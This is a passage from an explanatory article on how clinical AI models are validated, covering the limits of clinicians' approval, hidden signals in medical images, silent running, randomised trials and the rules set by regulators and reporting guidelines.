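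Clinicians' grades can also mislead, though less seriously, when a team uses them to choose between versions. Asgari and colleagues picked their two best sets of instructions by comparing errors in batches of 25 notes. The best result from many small batches is partly due to luck, so the same instructions would probably produce somewhat more errors on new consultations.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend testing the chosen version against the one it would replace, on cases held out from development. The clinicians who grade the outputs should not have helped to build the judge, and should not know which version produced which text or how the judge rated it. Once a team revises the system in response to these results, it needs new cases for the next test.

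They also propose a direct check on whether a judge can replace clinicians as the source of training labels. Developers would train two otherwise identical models, one on the judge's labels and the other on clinicians', and have clinicians compare the results. Among the studies that trained clinical models on judges' scores, Abou Mrad and colleagues found none that had made this comparison prospectively using clinical measures independent of the judge.

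## What clinicians' approval cannot establish

Studies of AI judges treat clinicians' grades as the ground truth, but hospitals adopt models to make patients healthier. Clinicians' approval of a model's outputs implies that patients will benefit only if the reviewers can judge this kind of case, correct outputs change what staff do, and the changed decisions improve patients' health.

Suppose a sepsis alert catches 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, and a panel of clinicians confirms all 80. Staff were already treating 40 of them. Staff act on the alert for 20 of the other 40, and earlier treatment saves one in ten of those 20, so the alert saves two lives. If staff had ignored the alert, it would have saved nobody, but the panel would still have confirmed all 80 cases.

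### When to trust an expert's judgement

Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about expertise but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain cues that are reliably connected to what is true or what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

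Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive, though at first they couldn't describe how. Researchers who questioned them about particular babies identified the cues they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. But people can also feel sure of an intuition that has no skill behind it, so a panel that is certain about a model's outputs may still be wrong.

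Reading an X-ray for a collapsed lung does well on both counts. The edge of the lung is often visible, and a CT scan can soon settle the question, though the radiologist learns from the scan only if someone passes on the result. Other findings are harder. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) cites a study of chest X-rays in which agreement between readers ranged from a kappa of 0.24 to 0.63, depending on the finding. A radiologist may be excellent at judging one finding and poor at judging another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions, including medicine.

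Doctors forecasting whether a patient will die within a year have many weak cues and poor feedback. They learn the outcome months later, often when the patient is under another doctor's care, and one death is weak evidence about whether 20% was the right forecast. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting typhoid, but was infecting patients by examining their tongues without washing his hands. Similarly, a doctor who expects a patient to die and advises against intensive treatment makes the forecast more likely to come true.

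The clinicians who rated rules for the Boston intensive-care model ranked groups of patients in roughly the right order of risk. That fits the two conditions, since intensive-care staff usually learn within days or weeks whether a patient survived.

When cues are weak, statistical rules tend to predict at least as well as people because they weigh the cues the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no clear difference. So a clinical panel's approval of one-year death forecasts would add little to a check against recorded deaths, and its disapproval would be weak evidence against the model.

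### Signals that experts cannot see

Kahneman and Klein also wrote that people will find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback. Image models have since detected strong signals that experts had missed.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a Google model on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. It identified a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.97 in two separate test populations. Eye doctors see thousands of retinas and know each patient's sex, so they had the feedback they needed to learn to do the same, but probably had no reason to practise.

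Poplin and colleagues asked ophthalmologists to describe which parts of 100 retinal photographs the heat maps highlighted, without telling them what the model was predicting. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from a smaller network trained to produce them, not from the model that scored 0.97. Like other heat maps, they also showed only where the evidence was.

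Measurement recovers part of the signal that experts "cannot see", because some of it lies in features they had never measured. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that judged sex in young adults from a combination of features, such as the shape of the disc, the angles of the vessels and the colour of the retina, and reached an AUROC of 0.78. Women tended to have a more oval disc, for example.

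Race in chest X-rays is a harder case. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. The researchers then used several sets of X-rays to try to explain the result.

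| Information given to the model | AUROC for race |
| --- | --- |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Recorded diagnoses alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| X-rays with the bone density information removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |

In most cases, the networks performed almost as well with only one ninth of the image. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues never found the feature responsible.

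The panel in the Google study noticed that bones stood out more in X-rays that a classifier labelled as Black patients'. The observation may be right, but a developer who removed the bones in response would probably have left a classifier almost as able to recognise race. The evidence for this, from Gichoya and colleagues' test, is strong but not conclusive, because some bone may have survived the removal.

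The signal is more available in some kinds of image than in others. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models identified age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos. They were much worse at identifying race, and their limited success seemed to come from recognising other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

Gichoya and colleagues showed that an X-ray contains information about race, but this does not prove that a pneumonia classifier uses it. A panel can't determine whether it does by reviewing the classifier's outputs. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of ill white patients and 28% of ill Black patients. Each missed X-ray looks like an ordinary miss, and the problem appears only when somebody counts the misses by group. With 100 ill patients in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance, but with 500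 in each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Gichoya and colleagues recommend explicit audits of performance by race, sex and age.

### False alarms that came early

A reviewer can also assess the current evidence correctly and still be wrong about the patient. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic trained a network to detect a weak left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, from an electrocardiogram. Ultrasound measurements supplied the correct answers, so the model could learn patterns in the tracing that no cardiologist had described. Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues (2021) call such patterns "largely unrecognizable to human interpreters" in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management*.

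On 52,870 new patients, the model's sensitivity was 86.3% and its specificity 85.7%. If 50 people in 1,000 had a weak heart muscle, it would find 43 of them and raise 136 false alarms. Cardiologists who checked those 136 against the ultrasound would confirm that all were false. But in the Mayo study, patients with a positive result and no weakness later developed it at four times the rate of patients with a negative result. Paul Friedman, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that the model was presumably picking up subtle changes that occur before the heart muscle weakens.

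The model might instead have detected something else that raises the risk, such as another heart condition. Most people with false alarms probably did not develop a weak ventricle over the following years. If 2% of people with a negative result did, about 8% of those with false alarms would have, or 11 of the 136. Cardiologists could not have identified those 11 from the tracings, and only years of follow-up showed that the group was at higher risk.

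### What reviewers can still contribute

Clinicians can still learn a lot about a model like this, mostly by examining patients and records instead of approving outputs. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that clinicians built without writing code. It predicted sex correctly for 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The team had the photographs graded for disease at the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.

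| Photographs | Number | Sex predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No disease at the fovea | 144 | 85.4% |
| Disease at the fovea | 108 | 69.4% |

Retina specialists cannot readily tell a man's retina from a woman's, so a panel asked to approve the model's predictions of sex would have been guessing. But they routinely grade retinas for disease, and their grading revealed a group of patients in whom the model did badly. The patients' ages did not explain the model's worse performance in this group.

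Checking the patient's record also helps. For one retinal photograph, the model's prediction contradicted the patient's reported sex but matched the genetic test. A developer with only the reported sex would have counted the prediction as an error, and examining the retina would not have corrected that mistake.

### When the model is better than its reviewers

Language models now raise the same problem for ordinary diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with two attending physicians on 79 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and each physician listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess the source, they answered "can't tell"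 more than 80% of the time. The table gives the number of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the stay | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | 52 | 43 | 38 |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 55 | 48 | 40 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 63 | 60 | 54 |

The gap was widest when there was least information. By admission, o1 was only three patients ahead of the better physician.

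A newer Microsoft tool diagnoses step by step, requesting evidence as a doctor would. *Science* published a study of it in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It scored 83% on those cases and 80% on a separate set from an emergency department, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Both tests were simulations, and Microsoft plans a hospital study.

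Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly, a reviewer working alone gets 60 right, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | 48 | 32 |
| Model wrong | 12 | 8 |

If a clinician reviews 100 diagnoses from a model that got 80 right, and approves only the 48 that match her own, the model's accuracy appears to be 48%. If she and the model never give the same wrong diagnosis, all 48 are correct, and so are 32 of the 52 she rejected.

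*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) compared the urgency levels that seven language models assigned to 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki with those assigned by physicians. The best two models matched the physicians' level 61.7% of the time (weighted kappa 0.467). Because the physicians' levels served as the correct answers, a model would have lost points for correctly disagreeing with them, as it would with any panel that supplies the correct answers.

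Reviewers don't always need to be better than the model. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker chess players can recognise the strength of a grandmaster's move when someone leads them through it, even if they would not have found it themselves. A physician may likewise recognise a correct diagnosis that she had missed. But a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis can also persuade her, so her recognition is safe to rely on only when she has something to check the diagnosis against. Brodeur and colleagues' graders had a target diagnosis, and scored how close each of o1's lists came to it.

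### Weighing risks for a particular patient

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis in written cases and health records. They argue that deciding what to do next is a different task because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes their October commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*: "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine". They say that someone must be accountable for that deviation, and that a clinician who will see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that bears no consequences.

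Rodman was also a senior author of the emergency department study, which included five written cases about managing patients. o1-preview's median score on those cases was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual resources. Parsons had written in August, in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), that doctors are still better at weighing what to do. The scores don't support that claim, but they may not refute it either, because the case writers had already decided which facts mattered, and physician experts had written a scoring rubric for a task that Parsons and Rodman say has no single correct answer.

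Their argument about accountability is stronger, but it establishes who should answer for a decision, not who would make the better one. For validation, it suggests that clinicians' review stays useful longest as evidence of acceptability. Even if a model diagnosed sepsis perfectly, somebody would still need to notice that acting on the alert was wrong for the invented patient who wanted only comfort care. But a reviewer who sees only the chart may not know what the patient wanted.

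### Correct outputs that change nothing

In the same paper, Brodeur and colleagues reuse results from an earlier study in which GPT-4 and 50 generalist physicians worked through six difficult diagnostic cases. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, only slightly higher than the 74% scored by physicians without it.

Many patients with a certain kind of heart attack are at low risk of complications and don't need intensive care. The leaders of an overcrowded intensive care unit in Duke University's health system asked Duke's innovation institute for a tool that would identify these patients in the emergency department. Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues (2023) report in *Accelerating health system innovation* that emergency physicians overwhelmingly ignored it. The physicians said they did not need a "tool to tell them how to do their job", and it made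 them enter data by hand outside their normal routine.

The intensive care clinicians wanted the tool, but another department had to use it. A panel of those clinicians could have approved every output without making their unit any less crowded. To get evidence about adoption, a developer therefore needs to recruit reviewers from the department that will do the extra work and watch them use the tool.

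A tool can also help staff without making them more accurate. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

### Silent running

A hospital can run a model silently before showing its output to staff. The model makes predictions from live data, nobody treating the patients sees them, and researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. Dutta and colleagues tested the second Epic sepsis model this way. A silent run reveals faults that may not show up in a tidy historical dataset, such as laboratory results that reach the computer hours after the nurse drew the blood.

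The silent run also gives the last undistorted measurement of accuracy, because a working alert changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose that during the silent run, 40 of every 100 flagged patients develop sepsis. The hospital then switches the alert on, nurses treat infections earlier, and 25 of every 100 do. The positive predictive value falls from 40% to 25%, although the alert is working as the hospital intended. A reviewer who read the charts afterwards would find 15 more apparent false alarms per 100 flagged patients.

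Clinicians can help at this stage by recording their own predictions for the same patients before anyone knows the outcome, which gives a fair comparison with the model. Ward staff are also the right people to decide how many false alarms are tolerable, because that is a judgement about workload. For an early warning system on general medical wards in Canada, clinicians accepted at most two false alarms for each true one, so the developers required a positive predictive value of at least 0.3.

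A silent run still cannot show what staff would do with the predictions, or whether it would help.

### Trials of patient benefit

A randomised trial tests the combined effect of every step from the model's output to the patient's health. Researchers randomly assign some patients to care with the model and others to care without it, then compare their health. They often randomise whole wards or hospitals, because a doctor who has learned from the model's alerts may also treat patients in the comparison group differently.

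Such trials need about 27,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, and more if researchers randomise by ward. Detecting a fall to 8% would take about 6,400. The estimate for the Canadian early warning system was about 25,000, and its developers planned to compare matched groups of patients instead. A panel can read fifty outputs in an afternoon, which helps to explain why approval is so much more common than evidence of benefit.

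The INFANT trial, which included about 47,000 women in the UK and Ireland, tested software that interprets the baby's heart rate during labour and alerts staff to worrying patterns. Poor outcomes, such as stillbirth, early death or signs of brain injury, occurred in 0.7% of births both with and without the software. Recognising a worrying pattern helps only if staff would otherwise have missed it and can act to change the outcome.

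Studies that are easier to run give weaker evidence. At Duke, the share of sepsis patients who received the full set of recommended early care rose from 31% to 64% after the emergency department introduced a sepsis alert. Sandhu and colleagues call the result preliminary. Duke had also trained nurses in a new role, monitoring the alerts and phoning the emergency physicians, so the increase cannot be credited to the model alone. The measure records whether staff completed the recommended steps, not whether more patients survived. The result is still good evidence that decisions changed, which could not be shown for the heart attack tool.

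### What regulators and journals ask for

Reporting guidelines call for researchers to describe clinicians' role in a study but set no standard for the quality of their judgement. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. If assessing the outcome requires subjective judgement, researchers should report the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics, and any steps taken to blind them. They should also state what expertise the model's users need. The 2025 extension for language models, TRIPOD-LLM, comes closer to covering expert review. It includes items on the instructions given to the people who label text, their number and background, and how far they agreed.

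The 2022 reporting guideline DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in which staff use a system on real patients. Researchers who follow it report how often users agreed with the system's recommendations, why they departed from them, and whether the advice changed their minds. They also report errors, harms and how easy the system was to use. Following the guideline would have put the objections to Duke's heart attack tool into the published record, but a study can meet every item without showing that patients benefited.

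US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The review condition concerns the software's design, so a developer cannot meet it by having a panel of clinicians approve the outputs. Software that analyses medical images or heart tracings does not qualify for the exemption, so models that use signals experts cannot see remain regulated as devices.

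In the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI that does count as a device, clinicians serve mainly as a source of correct answers. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they established the reference standard, including the qualifications of any clinicians involved, and report performance in relevant groups of patients. The agency's principles for good machine learning practice also call for testing the clinician and the model together where people remain involved. Manufacturers nevertheless bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which does not ordinarily require a trial of whether patients do better.
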